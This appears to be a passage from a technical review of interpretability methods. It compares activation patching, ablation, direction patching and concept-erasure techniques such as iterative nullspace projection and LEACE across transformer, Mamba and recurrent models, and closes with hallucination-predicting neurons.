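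Both conclusions are conditional. A restored unit is sufficient only in combination with everything the two prompts share. If restoring it brings back "Rome", that may be partly because the words "is in" still make a place name likely. Corrupting a unit is a harsher test of necessity than removing its information, because it gives the network wrong information instead of none. In the toy network, patching A reverses every answer, whereas zeroing it leaves an output of 0, which favours neither answer.

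Neither the Louvre prompt nor the Colosseum prompt is corrupted, so one run can test both necessity and sufficiency. If inserting the activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris", then the old activation was necessary for "Rome" and the new one is sufficient for "Paris", given everything else in the Colosseum run.

### Why patching and ablation disagree

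In the additive network that Khemais analyses, the margin is

m(x) = b + w₁u₁(x) + … + wₖuₖ(x).

Call the input that the experimenter alters the receiver, r, and the input that supplies the new value the donor, d. Patching unit i replaces uᵢ(r) with uᵢ(d) and leaves every other term alone, so the margin changes by

wᵢ[uᵢ(d) − uᵢ(r)].

Ablating the unit deletes its term, so the margin changes by

−wᵢuᵢ(r).

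The effect of patching a unit therefore depends on how much its activation differs between the two inputs, while the effect of ablating it depends on its activation on the receiver. Suppose only two units contribute to the margin, each with a weight of 1, and the sign of the margin decides the answer. Each unit has an activation of −0.5 on the receiver and 1 on the donor.

| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Margin |
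|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver, unaltered | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Receiver, unit 1 patched from the donor | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Receiver, unit 1 ablated | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Donor, unaltered | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Donor, unit 1 patched from the receiver | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Donor, unit 1 ablated | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Units 1 and 2 are identical, and patching either one flips the receiver's answer, while ablating either one doesn't. An experimenter who only patched the receiver would conclude that either unit can decide the answer, while one who only ablated would conclude that neither matters. Each unit supplies half of the receiver's margin, so ablating one leaves the other's half, which still has the right sign. Patching a unit replaces its half with a larger contribution of the opposite sign.

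Khemais's paper is a single-author preprint, but this part is short enough to check by hand. The last three rows, which follow from the same formulas, suggest that much of the conflict is between sufficiency and necessity. Patching in the other direction also changes the margin by 1.5, but the donor's margin starts at 2, so its answer stays the same. Patching both ways would therefore have shown that each unit is sufficient for the positive answer and neither is necessary, which is also what ablation shows on the donor.

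The rest of the conflict comes from using zero as the replacement. Setting unit 1 to 0.25, its average over these two inputs, moves the receiver's margin by 0.75, half as far as patching does. This always happens in an additive model, because the average of two values lies halfway between them. Khemais's proof that neither effect bounds the other applies to deletion, not to mean ablation over the same pair.

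Khemais also looked for the disagreement in small trained transformers. Each prompt listed three pairs of keys and values and asked for the value of one key. One marker was followed by the key itself, and another by a stand-in that the model had to convert into the key by a fixed rule. In one network, patching the output of the first MLP between the two formats flipped 85% of answers. When Khemais edited the weights behind the same output to remove the directions that differed between the formats, the network still answered 57% of the receiving prompts correctly. Nearly all the errors came from treating the stand-in as the key itself, so the edit had removed the conversion but left the lookup intact. Khemais presents this as a case of sufficiency without necessity, but 43% of answers were wrong after the ablation, so the component was hardly dispensable. The two methods disagreed only about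 how much it mattered.

### Finding out what a unit carries

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, compared the effects of swapping and zeroing the same components. Given "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", GPT-2 small ranks "Yahoo" first. When they replaced the output of its first MLP at the last token with the output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in", "Yahoo" fell to 95th place.

For each intervention, they averaged the squared change in the margin over 500 such pairs and divided the average by twice the variance of the margin. For the first MLP, the result was 2.31 times as large for swapping as for zeroing. Their method, which uses both interventions, ranked this component first among the model's 24 attention and MLP components, while zero ablation ranked it ninth.

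Part of that gap comes from how the two scores are calculated. In an additive model with donors drawn at random, the average squared change is 2w²Var(u) for swapping and w²(Var(u) + E[u]²) for zeroing. A unit with an average of zero therefore scores twice as high under swapping, regardless of what information it carries. This is why unit A of the toy network scored 2 under resampling and 1 under zeroing. Guo and colleagues chose donors that resembled the receivers, so a factor of two is only a rough guide, but a ratio of 2.31 isn't by itself evidence of a special kind of component.

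Their more informative experiment varied what the two prompts had in common. Swapping the first MLP scored 0.214 when the donor differed in both subject and relation, 0.172 when it shared the subject, and only 0.081 when it shared the relation (two prompts about citizenship, for instance). For the tenth attention layer, sharing the subject cut the score from 0.067 to 0.014, while sharing the relation made little difference. So at this position the first MLP mainly carries information about the relation, and the attention layer mainly carries information about the subject. Zeroing either component would not have revealed this, because zeroing removes everything the component carries at once.

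### Depth, distance and the top of the stack

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) combined patching with ablation on a task whose structure they knew exactly. They trained two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, on strings of balanced brackets such as ([{}]). A closing bracket has to match the most recently opened bracket that is still open, which is called the top of the stack. The strings also have depth, which is the number of brackets currently open, and distance, which is how far apart two brackets are in the tree formed by the nesting.

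Probes could decode all three quantities, though not equally well. The correlation between estimated and true values was 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. The probe for the type of bracket at the top of the stack was always right. The second layer's attention put at least 98% of its weight on the correct bracket.

Sharma and colleagues then intervened and measured accuracy on pairs of brackets at least ten positions apart.

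| Intervention | Change in accuracy | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Remove two directions that encode distance | 0.000 | −0.197 |
| Remove eight directions that encode distance | −0.015 | −0.485 |
| Block attention to the top of the stack | −0.967 | −0.014 |

Removing the depth directions had no effect on performance on the harder versions of the task, which were also the versions used for the attention test. Evidently, these models need to attend to the top of the stack but perform almost as well without the decoded depth and distance directions in the residual stream.

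However, the table compares two kinds of intervention as well as different quantities. When Sharma and colleagues removed the direction that encodes the top of the stack from the residual stream, the effect was also much smaller than when they blocked attention. The probes read the residual stream after the second layer, when the model has already found the matching bracket, so removing a direction there can only show whether the final conversion into logits relies on it.

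A further test suggests that the model may use depth and distance after all. Attention computes its weights by comparing vectors called queries and keys. When the researchers removed the probes' directions from these vectors, attention to the correct bracket fell by between 0.78 and 0.89. They compared this drop with the weak effects of removing directions from the residual stream, but not with the effect of removing random directions from the queries and keys. They removed between 8 and 32 of only 64 dimensions, so some of the drop may be unrelated to what those directions encode. It is therefore fair to call the directions "not needed" in the residual stream, but perhaps not in computing attention.

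In the patching experiment, Sharma and colleagues changed the type of an opening bracket so that the model predicted the wrong closing bracket. They then copied the residual stream from the clean run into the corrupted one, at one position and one stage of the computation at a time. At the closing position, patching before the second attention layer recovered none of the correct answers, and patching after it recovered all of them. They acknowledge that complete recovery was guaranteed, because the only remaining computation is at that position and starts from the clean values. The failure before that layer is the useful result because it suggests that information about bracket type reaches the closing position only through the second layer's attention.

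This patching experiment could not have tested depth. Changing a bracket's type leaves the depth unchanged, so a unit that carried only depth would have the same value in both runs, and exchanging that value would have no effect. Testing depth this way would require a pair of strings that differ in depth.

The mechanism also varied between training runs. Another bracket model reached similar accuracy using attention in the first layer. Sharma and colleagues trained four more models to make verbs agree with their subjects in simple English sentences. In three of them, blocking the second layer's attention from the verb to the subject cut accuracy to chance. In the fourth, they had to block this attention in both layers to get the same result.

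### Interactions with the rest of the network

A patch changes one unit while the rest of the network stays in its original state, and the effect may depend on that state. Vaidyanathan and colleagues work out how much. Write Y(s, v) for the margin when the rest of the network runs on prompt s and the unit has its value from prompt v, with c for clean and k for corrupted. Then

- restoring the unit has the effect Y(k, c) − Y(k, k)
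- corrupting the unit has the effect Y(c, c) − Y(c, k)

and the second minus the first is the interaction,

Y(c, c) − Y(c, k) − Y(k, c) + Y(k, k).

In an additive model, the interaction is zero. In the two-unit example, both effects are 1.5, and the answer flips in only one direction because the two margins start at different distances from zero. In a transformer, later layers combine a unit's output nonlinearly with information that bypassed the unit in the residual stream, so the interaction is generally not zero. Khemais measured a similar quantity for 39 sets of ablated components and found that the additive model predicted the altered network's answers less well when the interaction was larger (a rank correlation of −0.83).

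The interaction can be almost as large as the effect itself. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of sentences like the one about Mary and John, with three different names in the corrupted version. Restoring one head that copies the answer to the end of the sentence raised the margin by 2.575, more than restoring any other head. Corrupting the same head lowered the margin by only 0.294, which ranked it twelfth.

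Nine heads that help the model detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. All nine ranked in the top 26 when corrupted, but restoring them had almost no effect because they work only through other heads, which were still corrupted. An experimenter who used only one direction would underrate either the copying head or the nine detection heads.

The size of the problem depends on the choice of prompts. In a subject–verb agreement task where the two prompts differed in one word, the rankings from restoring and corrupting had a correlation of 0.996. For the sentences about Mary and John, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted version swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three different names. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three different names was 0.15. Consistent with these results, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction can't exceed the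 product of how far the unit moves, how far the rest of the network moves, and how sharply the later computation curves between those states.

Closely matched prompts therefore give more consistent results, but they also hide some units. Swapping the names leaves the repetition in place, and with those prompts none of the four induction heads (a subset of the nine detectors) ranked in the top 26 under corrupting. With three different names, one of them ranked second.

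Single-unit results may also fail to predict what a group of units does. Corrupting the 26 heads that earlier researchers had identified as the circuit for this task lowered the margin by about 4.8, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads supported the right answer when the circuit was intact but the wrong one when it was corrupted.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend measuring the interaction rather than subtracting it or giving up patching, since it shows when a conclusion about a unit depends on the state of other units. Ablating a unit in an otherwise normal run also measures its effect in one particular state of the network, but without a second prompt, researchers have no matching measurement to show how much that state matters.

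### Patching a direction through a dormant pathway

Patching a head or an MLP replaces its whole output. To patch a direction, the experimenter changes only the activation's value along it. If h is the receiver's activation, h′ is the donor's, and d is a direction of length one, the patched activation is

h + (h′·d − h·d)d.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can produce the expected answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Its example is a network with three hidden units, whose values are (x, 0, x) and whose outgoing weights are 0, 2 and 1. The output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x. The first unit copies the input but isn't connected to the output, like B in the toy network. The second is connected but dormant, because it is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

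Let the receiver be x = 1 and the donor x = 5. Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Suppose we instead patch the direction halfway between the first two units, d = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The donor and receiver differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds 2 to each of the first two units. The activation becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The network gives the donor's answer even though the patch didn't change the third unit, which normally carries the input to the output. The disconnected unit supplied the difference between the inputs, and the dormant unit passed it to the output.

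Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, again on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their pairs differed only in which name came first, so a successful patch should make the model prefer the wrong name. They used an optimiser to find the direction that had the greatest effect when exchanged, once in an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant for the task and once in the residual stream. The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but outputs 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations can't affect anything later. The table also shows the results after they removed the disconnected part of each direction. For the residual stream, this was the part that three important later heads don't use in their queries.

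| Patch | Reduction in margin | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average. The direction in the residual stream worked with or without its disconnected part, but the direction in the MLP lost most of its effect without that part. Exchanging the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. It should have weakened that answer if the MLP normally carried the order of the names.

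Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and see these results as facts about how networks spread information over many neurons. They point out that the small network's third unit, which Makelov and colleagues consider the right answer, fails the same test. The unit's direction is (0, 0, 1), and the connected part of that direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the connected part changes the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the full effect.

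That calculation leaves the connected part at its reduced length of about 0.45. Rescaling it to length one, as the patching formula assumes, changes the output to 5, and the third unit passes. The arithmetic doesn't support Wu and colleagues' statement that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger. But the suspect direction then passes too, because in a network with a single output the connected part of any direction lies along the same line. The small network therefore can't show that the test works. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the network's distinction between faithful and disconnected directions artificial, since rotating the coordinates can make the suspect direction the faithful one. They argue that this defence isn't available in GPT-2, where the rotation would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream.

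Wu and colleagues have two stronger objections to the experiments. The first is that the direction in the MLP flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything rather than a misleading success. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a task, so a component that removes nearly half of the margin matters even if the answer stays the same. The second objection is that, in an experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. With thousands of dimensions to choose from, an optimiser could probably find a direction that works for that pair but that the model doesn't use for other facts.

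The two groups disagree more about their conclusions than about their measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching along the best direction in the residual stream produced the intended answer 70% of the time, compared with 4% for the best direction in the MLP. On either account, a successful patch along a fitted direction shows that the network can respond to that change. Showing that the network ordinarily relies on the direction takes more evidence. Exchanging the whole component is a useful check, though it could miss two directions whose effects normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues accept that this could happen but think it unlikely to happen in as many MLPs as their argument would require.

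### Locating a fact and editing it

The place where patching locates a fact doesn't predict where an edit to that fact will succeed, though it should if patching finds where the model stores the fact. In 2022, Meng and colleagues located factual information with a form of patching, then changed individual facts by adding a simple correction to the output weights of one MLP. But according to Makelov and colleagues, Hase and colleagues later found that such edits also work in layers where the fact is apparently not stored.

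This could mean that patching finds the wrong place, or that a successful edit is poor evidence of where a fact is stored. Makelov and colleagues argue for the second explanation. They show that an edit of this kind is nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction in the MLP's hidden activations, and they constructed the matching intervention for a range of edits to GPT-2 XL. After they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output, the intervention moved the new answer's probability less than a thousandth of the way from its starting value to 1. An edit can apparently activate a dormant pathway in many different MLPs, whether or not the model uses them to recall the fact.

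If that is right, Hase and colleagues' result isn't evidence against using patching to find the components that a model normally uses. But it does mean that a successful edit at a location found by patching doesn't independently confirm the finding, because the edit might have worked just as well elsewhere.

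## The case for removing every copy of the information

Ablation and patching both test a particular unit, but a model may hold the same information elsewhere, as the toy network does in A and B. To find out whether the model needs the information, rather than one particular copy of it, a researcher has to make every copy unavailable to the rest of the network.

Jiang makes the fullest case for removing every copy of the information, as a criticism of a common experiment. In that experiment, a researcher trains a probe to predict a quantity, deletes the direction the probe found, and uses the change in the model's accuracy to judge whether the model depends on that quantity.

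Suppose an activation has two coordinates that both equal y, so h = (y, y), and the probe uses only the first. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second coordinate. If the model's later layers use the first coordinate, accuracy collapses, and if they use the second, accuracy doesn't change. In both cases y was still present in the layer, so neither result shows whether the model needs y.

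Jiang concludes that neither a large drop nor a drop of zero can show whether the model needs y. It is a mistake to treat either as a result about y, because each is a result about only one coordinate. A large drop still shows that the model depends on the first coordinate for those inputs, and Li and Janson wanted to answer that kind of question.

### Refitting the probe

Training a new probe on the ablated activations is an easy way to check whether an ablation removed the information. If the new probe is as accurate as the old one, the information is still there.

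Jiang ran this check on small four-layer models of five designs: a transformer, two versions of Mamba (which updates a running state instead of using attention), and two older recurrent networks, the LSTM and the GRU. Each design learned three tasks, with four training runs per task:

- Parity: is the number of 1s so far in a string of bits odd or even?
- Permutations: what order are three objects in after a series of swaps and rotations?
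- Bracket depth: how many brackets are currently open, up to ten?

The model has to give the current value at every position, and the probe predicts that same value from the model's activations.

In the transformer's first layer, the probe for bracket depth had an accuracy of 1.000 before the ablation, and a new probe had the same accuracy afterward. In Mamba's last layer, the accuracy for parity was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. In 58 of the 60 trained models, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old probe's. The other two were Mamba models trained on parity. A probe for more than two values uses several directions, and deleting all of them still left the quantity readable.

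Deleting the single direction reduced the models' accuracy by about a third on bracket depth, but by only 0 to 4.9% on parity and permutations. Parity is the answer the models have to give, so the usual interpretation of these results, that the models need depth but hardly need parity, can't be right.

The 4.9% figure is less certain than the refitting result. In an appendix, Jiang reports average drops of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer from what seems to be the same ablation on parity, and doesn't explain the discrepancy.

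### Iterative nullspace projection

If deleting one direction isn't enough, a researcher can keep deleting directions until new probes fail, as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) developed this procedure to remove gender from word vectors. For a property with two values, each round trains a linear classifier with weight vector w and replaces every activation x with x − (x·w)w/|w|², which has no component along w. The method is called iterative nullspace projection because the vectors with no component along w form the nullspace of w.

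Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so n rounds remove n dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the rounds together are equivalent to a single projection, which an experimenter can apply inside a running model.

On word vectors, 35 rounds of the procedure reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words from 100% to 49.3%. But a small nonlinear network trained on the same altered vectors still got 85.0% right. The procedure removes the information a linear classifier can use, which may not be all the information the vectors contain.

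### From almost no effect to almost total failure

Jiang applied the procedure at the first layer where each quantity became readable, with a limit of 100 directions out of 128. The relative loss is

(normal accuracy − accuracy after erasure) / (normal accuracy − chance),

so 0 means no harm and 1 means that the model is reduced to guessing. The table gives averages over four runs. Chance is 0.500 for parity and 0.167 for permutations.

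| Task | Model | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy | Relative loss | Loss from random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 96 | 0.656 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Parity | Mamba | 72 | 0.512 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Parity | Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Parity | LSTM | 100 | 0.859 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Parity | GRU | 100 | 0.646 | 0.779 | 0.024 |
| Permutations | Transformer | 96 | 0.194 | 0.968 | 0.039 |
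| Permutations | Mamba | 97 | 0.222 | 0.974 | 0.010 |
| Permutations | Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.184 | 0.981 | 0.021 |
| Permutations | LSTM | 100 | 0.561 | 0.925 | 0.000 |
| Permutations | GRU | 100 | 0.349 | 0.853 | 0.028 |

In nine of the ten combinations, the relative loss was between 0.78 and 0.98. Removing random subspaces of the same size caused a loss of at most 0.039. Jiang concludes that the models do rely on these representations and that the near-zero results came from the method.

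The contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because in seven of the ten combinations at least one run reached the limit of 100 directions before probes fell to chance. The LSTM lost nearly all of its accuracy on parity, but a new probe could still read parity 86% of the time. By Jiang's standard, that erasure failed to remove the information, so it can't show that the model needs it. Mamba-2 provides the strongest evidence, since on both tasks probe accuracy fell almost to chance and the model's accuracy collapsed.

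A more serious problem is that most of these ten erasures took place after the last layer, where little remains except the output layer. The output layer is usually linear, and a linear layer can't produce an answer that no linear function of its inputs can predict. The erasures targeted the answer itself, so a complete erasure was almost certain to make the model fail.

For parity, deleting one particular direction should even have the same effect. With a linear output layer, the margin between "odd" and "even" depends on one weighted sum of the final activations. Deleting the direction of those weights from the activations would give every input the same margin. If deleting the probe's direction did almost nothing, the probe had found a different direction from the one the model uses. That supports Jiang's warning about probe directions, but it doesn't show that the model holds many copies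 of parity.

Bracket depth is a better test because it becomes readable in the first three layers, with at least one more layer to run. Removing 100 random directions is very destructive on this task, so the fairest comparison is after removing 32. Removing the 32 directions that the probes found caused a relative loss of 0.83 in the transformer, against 0.04 for random directions, and losses of 0.56 and 0.67 in the two Mamba models, against at most 0.03. The LSTM and GRU results are weaker because removing random directions caused losses of 0.28 and 0.14. These models clearly depend on the directions that the probes found. It is less certain that they depend on depth itself, because even after 100 deletions new probes had accuracies of 0.31 to 0.45, against a chance level of 0.09.

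In one Mamba run on parity, the erasure finished after 23 directions and a new probe scored 0.514, but the model still solved the task as well as before. This is the only run in which a completed erasure did not reduce performance.

The result is hard to attribute to later layers recomputing parity, because this was the last layer. The final normalisation step is nonlinear, so it may have made readable a trace of parity that linear probes couldn't find. Or the probes may have missed something that the output layer could use. Either way, information can be available to the model even when a probe fails to find it.

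### Pretrained models

Jiang repeated the test on two larger models, Pythia-160M (a transformer) and Mamba-130M, after training them further on each task. The limit was now 256 of 768 directions.

| Task | Model | Probe before | New probe after | Relative loss | Loss from random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Pythia | 0.981 | 0.538 | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Parity | Mamba | 0.980 | 0.635 | 0.89 | 0.013 |
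| Bracket depth | Pythia | 0.985 | 0.420 | 0.92 | 0.418 |
| Bracket depth | Mamba | 0.987 | 0.492 | 0.71 | 0.103 |

Only 4 of the 16 runs reached chance within the limit. Jiang therefore treats the losses as lower bounds on the loss from complete erasure, but that assumes all the harm comes from losing the target quantity. The losses also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity.

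In the same Mamba model, deleting the probe's parity direction after the last layer had lowered performance by only 0.02%. Activations varied no more along this direction than along a random one, so the deletion had hardly changed them. This may be because researchers often rescale every coordinate to the same spread when training a probe. Converting the probe's weights back to the original scale then exaggerates coordinates that barely vary. A deletion may therefore have no effect only because it removed almost nothing.

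Deleting the probe's direction had almost no effect, but patching the whole activation at roughly the same place had a large one. Jiang copied Mamba's activation at one position, just before the last layer, from a clean run into a corrupted run. This restored 97.5% of the lost logit on parity and 98.4% on bracket depth, so the activation as a whole was nearly sufficient for the answer.

The layer where a probe works best is also a poor guide to where deleting its direction does the most harm. The probe for bracket depth in Mamba was most accurate (99.0%) after the last of the 24 layers, but deleting its direction there reduced performance by only 0.7%. The same kind of deletion four layers earlier reduced it by 46%. Testing only the layer where the probe was most accurate would have missed nearly all of the effect.

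### Many units, one direction

Information can also be duplicated across units that all contribute to the same direction, and deleting that direction removes all their contributions at once. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, found an example in a language model with 125 million parameters. Part of each MLP consisted of units designed to compute "A and B" or "A and not B", which made some of them unusually easy to interpret.

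One unit in the first layer distinguished common function words and punctuation from content words such as "Nintendo". Ablating it changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats (a rise in loss of 0.001 nats lowers the correct token's probability by about 0.1%). But removing the function–content direction from the whole layer's output raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of equal length. The ratio was 228 for a unit that tracked sentence boundaries.

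Oskin argues that researchers who ablate units instead of directions will systematically underestimate how much a feature matters. But the ratios don't show how large the effects were, because removing a random direction may have almost no effect. The result is also slightly at odds with Jiang's, because here deleting one direction was enough to reveal a dependence that ablating one unit had missed.

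*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) reports another case in GPT-2 small, using the sentences in which Mary gives John an apple. Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on the model's activations at the end of such sentences. For each of the sixteen names used, at least one feature was much more active when that name was the right answer than when it was the repeated name.

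Ablating one of these features lowered the margin by an average of 0.67 on sentences whose answer was that feature's name, and barely changed it on other sentences. Ablating the fifteen most selective features together lowered the average margin from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still chose the right name 98.4% of the time. Munigety infers that the model has redundant pathways.

That may be true, but the fifteen features removed in the experiment weren't copies of the same information. The ten most selective features belong to ten different names, so for most sentences the ablation probably removed only one or two features relevant to the answer. This would explain why removing all fifteen lowered the average margin less than removing a single feature lowered the margin on sentences for that feature's name. The fifteen features also accounted for only 31% of the variance in the activations,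 while the full autoencoder accounted for 99.7%. The answer could have been encoded elsewhere in the activations, but Munigety didn't refit a probe to check.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested a wider deletion in Ouro, a model that runs the same layers several times. Deleting one concept's direction during the second pass left all 42 test answers intact, while deleting ten directions left only 6 intact. But those ten were the directions that best reconstructed the whole activation, so deleting them probably destroyed much more than that concept.

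### The number of directions is not the number of copies

Iterative nullspace projection can need several rounds even when there is only one copy of the information, so the number of rounds is not a reliable count of copies. Jiang treats it as something like a count in saying that 768-dimensional layers hold the target far more redundantly than 128-dimensional ones.

Suppose an activation is h = (y + n, n), where y is +1 or −1 and n is noise unrelated to y. The first coordinate minus the second is exactly y, so a least-squares probe uses the direction (1, −1). Deleting that direction replaces both coordinates with their average, n + y/2. If the noise stays between −0.5 and 0.5, a new probe can still read y perfectly. The layer had only one copy of y, but the probe's direction partly serves to cancel noise, so deleting it left some of the signal behind. Deleting the first coordinate would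 have removed y completely.

In the example (y, y), by contrast, one deletion removes both copies if the probe weights both coordinates equally, as probes that penalise large weights tend to do. Deleting the probe's direction, (1, 1), from (y, y) leaves (0, 0).

For a property with two values, removing one direction from the activations is in principle enough to block linear probes. That direction runs from the average activation for one value to the average for the other. Removing it makes the averages equal, so a linear probe trained in the usual way can't use the activations to predict the property. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing this direction from word vectors hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of iterative projection, and disturbed the relationships between other words less.

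Recent results on language models agree:

- *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) compared erasure methods on seven properties in three models and trained a new probe after every edit. Average accuracy fell from 0.893 to 0.669 after 20 rounds of iterative projection, and to 0.663 after a single-direction edit called LEACE, which makes the smallest change that blocks linear probes. Random deletions had almost no effect.
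- *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) examined how well activations in five models reveal whether an answer is correct, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Deleting one specially optimised direction reduced the score to between 0.48 and 0.51. After 32 rounds of iterative projection it was still between 0.58 and 0.75.

How much an erasure harms the model also depends on the method. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the BERT experiment of Elazar and colleagues with all three methods. Each made the grammatical properties much harder to decode, but iterative projection had a much larger effect on the model than the other two. So some of the harm in the original experiment probably came from deleting more than necessary. The same may be true of Jiang's results, and repeating them with a single well-chosen direction for parity would be a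 simple way to check.

### Complete and selective erasure

Random deletions only partly control for damage to signals other than the target. Deleting 100 random directions out of 128 removes about 78% of any given signal on average, but the weaker signal that remains usually has the same sign. That can be enough to give the right answer for a yes-or-no quantity such as parity. A probe-guided erasure removes some signals entirely, possibly including ones other than the target. A stricter control would erase an unrelated property using the same number of directions.

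Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measure the two requirements separately in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*. An intervention is complete if it fully removes or changes the target property, and selective if it leaves other properties alone. They tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", with the verb hidden. The target property was whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural, and the property to leave alone was the number of the nearby noun, "keys".

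They trained separate probes for the two properties on normal activations and then applied them to the edited ones. For a removal, completeness is

1 − (k/(k − 1))·δ,

where k is the number of possible values and δ is the distance between the probe's probabilities and an even split. Completeness is 1 if the probe gives every value the same probability. If the experimenter instead changes the property to another value, completeness measures how strongly the probe favours the new value. Selectivity starts at 1 and falls as the probe for the other noun changes its output. The table shows each method at the strength that best balanced the two.

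| Intervention in BERT's final layer | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Remove number, by iterative projection | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Remove number, by optimised projection (RLACE) | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Change number, using the same classifiers as iterative projection (AlterRep) | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Change number, using the gradient of a nonlinear probe (FGSM) | 0.89 | 0.40 |

A completeness of 0.33 means that the probe still gave about 83% probability to one of the two values on average. AlterRep did far better with the same classifiers by pushing the activation to the other side of their boundaries instead of projecting it onto them. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal itself is the problem. Changing "boy" to "boys" produces an ordinary sentence, but an English sentence can't have a version where "boy" is neither singular nor plural, so it is unclear what activation a perfect removal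 should produce.

This is a strong argument for exchanging values instead of erasing them, though the low scores may exaggerate the problem. The probes were not trained on erased activations, and a probe can make confident predictions on unfamiliar inputs even when they contain no information about the property. Refitting the probes on erased activations would have tested whether this happened. Canby and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but see it as another consequence of removal having no natural counterpart.

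Jiang's check has the opposite weakness, because a refitted linear probe can detect a remaining linear trace but can miss a nonlinear one, as the recovery of gender from word vectors showed. Jiang found that nonlinear probes were hardly better than linear ones in the main layers studied, but this was before the erasure, when linear probes were already nearly perfect. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes a choice between linear methods, which have guarantees but are incomplete, and nonlinear methods, which remove more but usually lack guarantees. It proposes a nonlinear method with guarantees under stated conditions.

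Even a successful linear erasure may not last beyond the layer where it is applied. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase one numerical quantity from the first block's output. The share of its variance that a new linear probe could explain fell from 0.903 to almost zero, but returned to 0.909 after the next block's attention component, compared with 0.912 in the unedited model. The later computation may have rebuilt the quantity or formed a different representation of it, possibly from nonlinear traces.

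Erasing a quantity from one layer doesn't make it unavailable to the rest of the network. The choice of layer may also matter more in some models than in others. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) found that concept directions persisted through later layers in Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT, so suppressing them worked about equally well at any of those layers. The choice of layer mattered more in Qwen and Gemma. The first three families are older and handle word order differently, so the cause of the difference isn't clear.

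## The case for prediction without a causal role

If the goal is only to predict a model's errors, any unit that reliably signals them in advance is useful, whether or not it contributes to them. Similarly, a barometer helps forecast storms, even though preventing its needle from moving wouldn't prevent a storm.

Ablation tests whether a unit causes errors, not whether it predicts them. In the toy network, unit B predicts the answer every time, even though zeroing it changes nothing.

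An ablation that shows no causal effect therefore neither refutes nor supports the claim that a unit predicts later outputs. Anyone who proposes a unit as a warning sign still has to show that it works on new inputs and that it improves on signs that are easier to compute, such as the model's own confidence.

### The original hallucination neurons

Researchers have tested this view most thoroughly on hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are false or unsupported. Gao, Chen and colleagues reported in *H-Neurons* (December 2025) that a tiny fraction of a model's MLP neurons could predict hallucinations.

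They sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever declining to answer. For every neuron they then computed

(size of the neuron's own contribution) / (size of the whole MLP's output),

and averaged this share over the tokens that stated the answer, such as a name or a date, and separately over the rest of the response. A classifier learned to pick out the answer tokens of false answers from everything else. A neuron that was active for all answers, or for all text, was therefore little help to it.

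Training also penalized the total size of the classifier's weights (an L1 penalty), which drives most weights to exactly zero. In six models, the classifier kept between 0.001% and 0.035% of the neurons. Gao and colleagues call those with positive weights H-neurons, because they contribute more when the answer is false.

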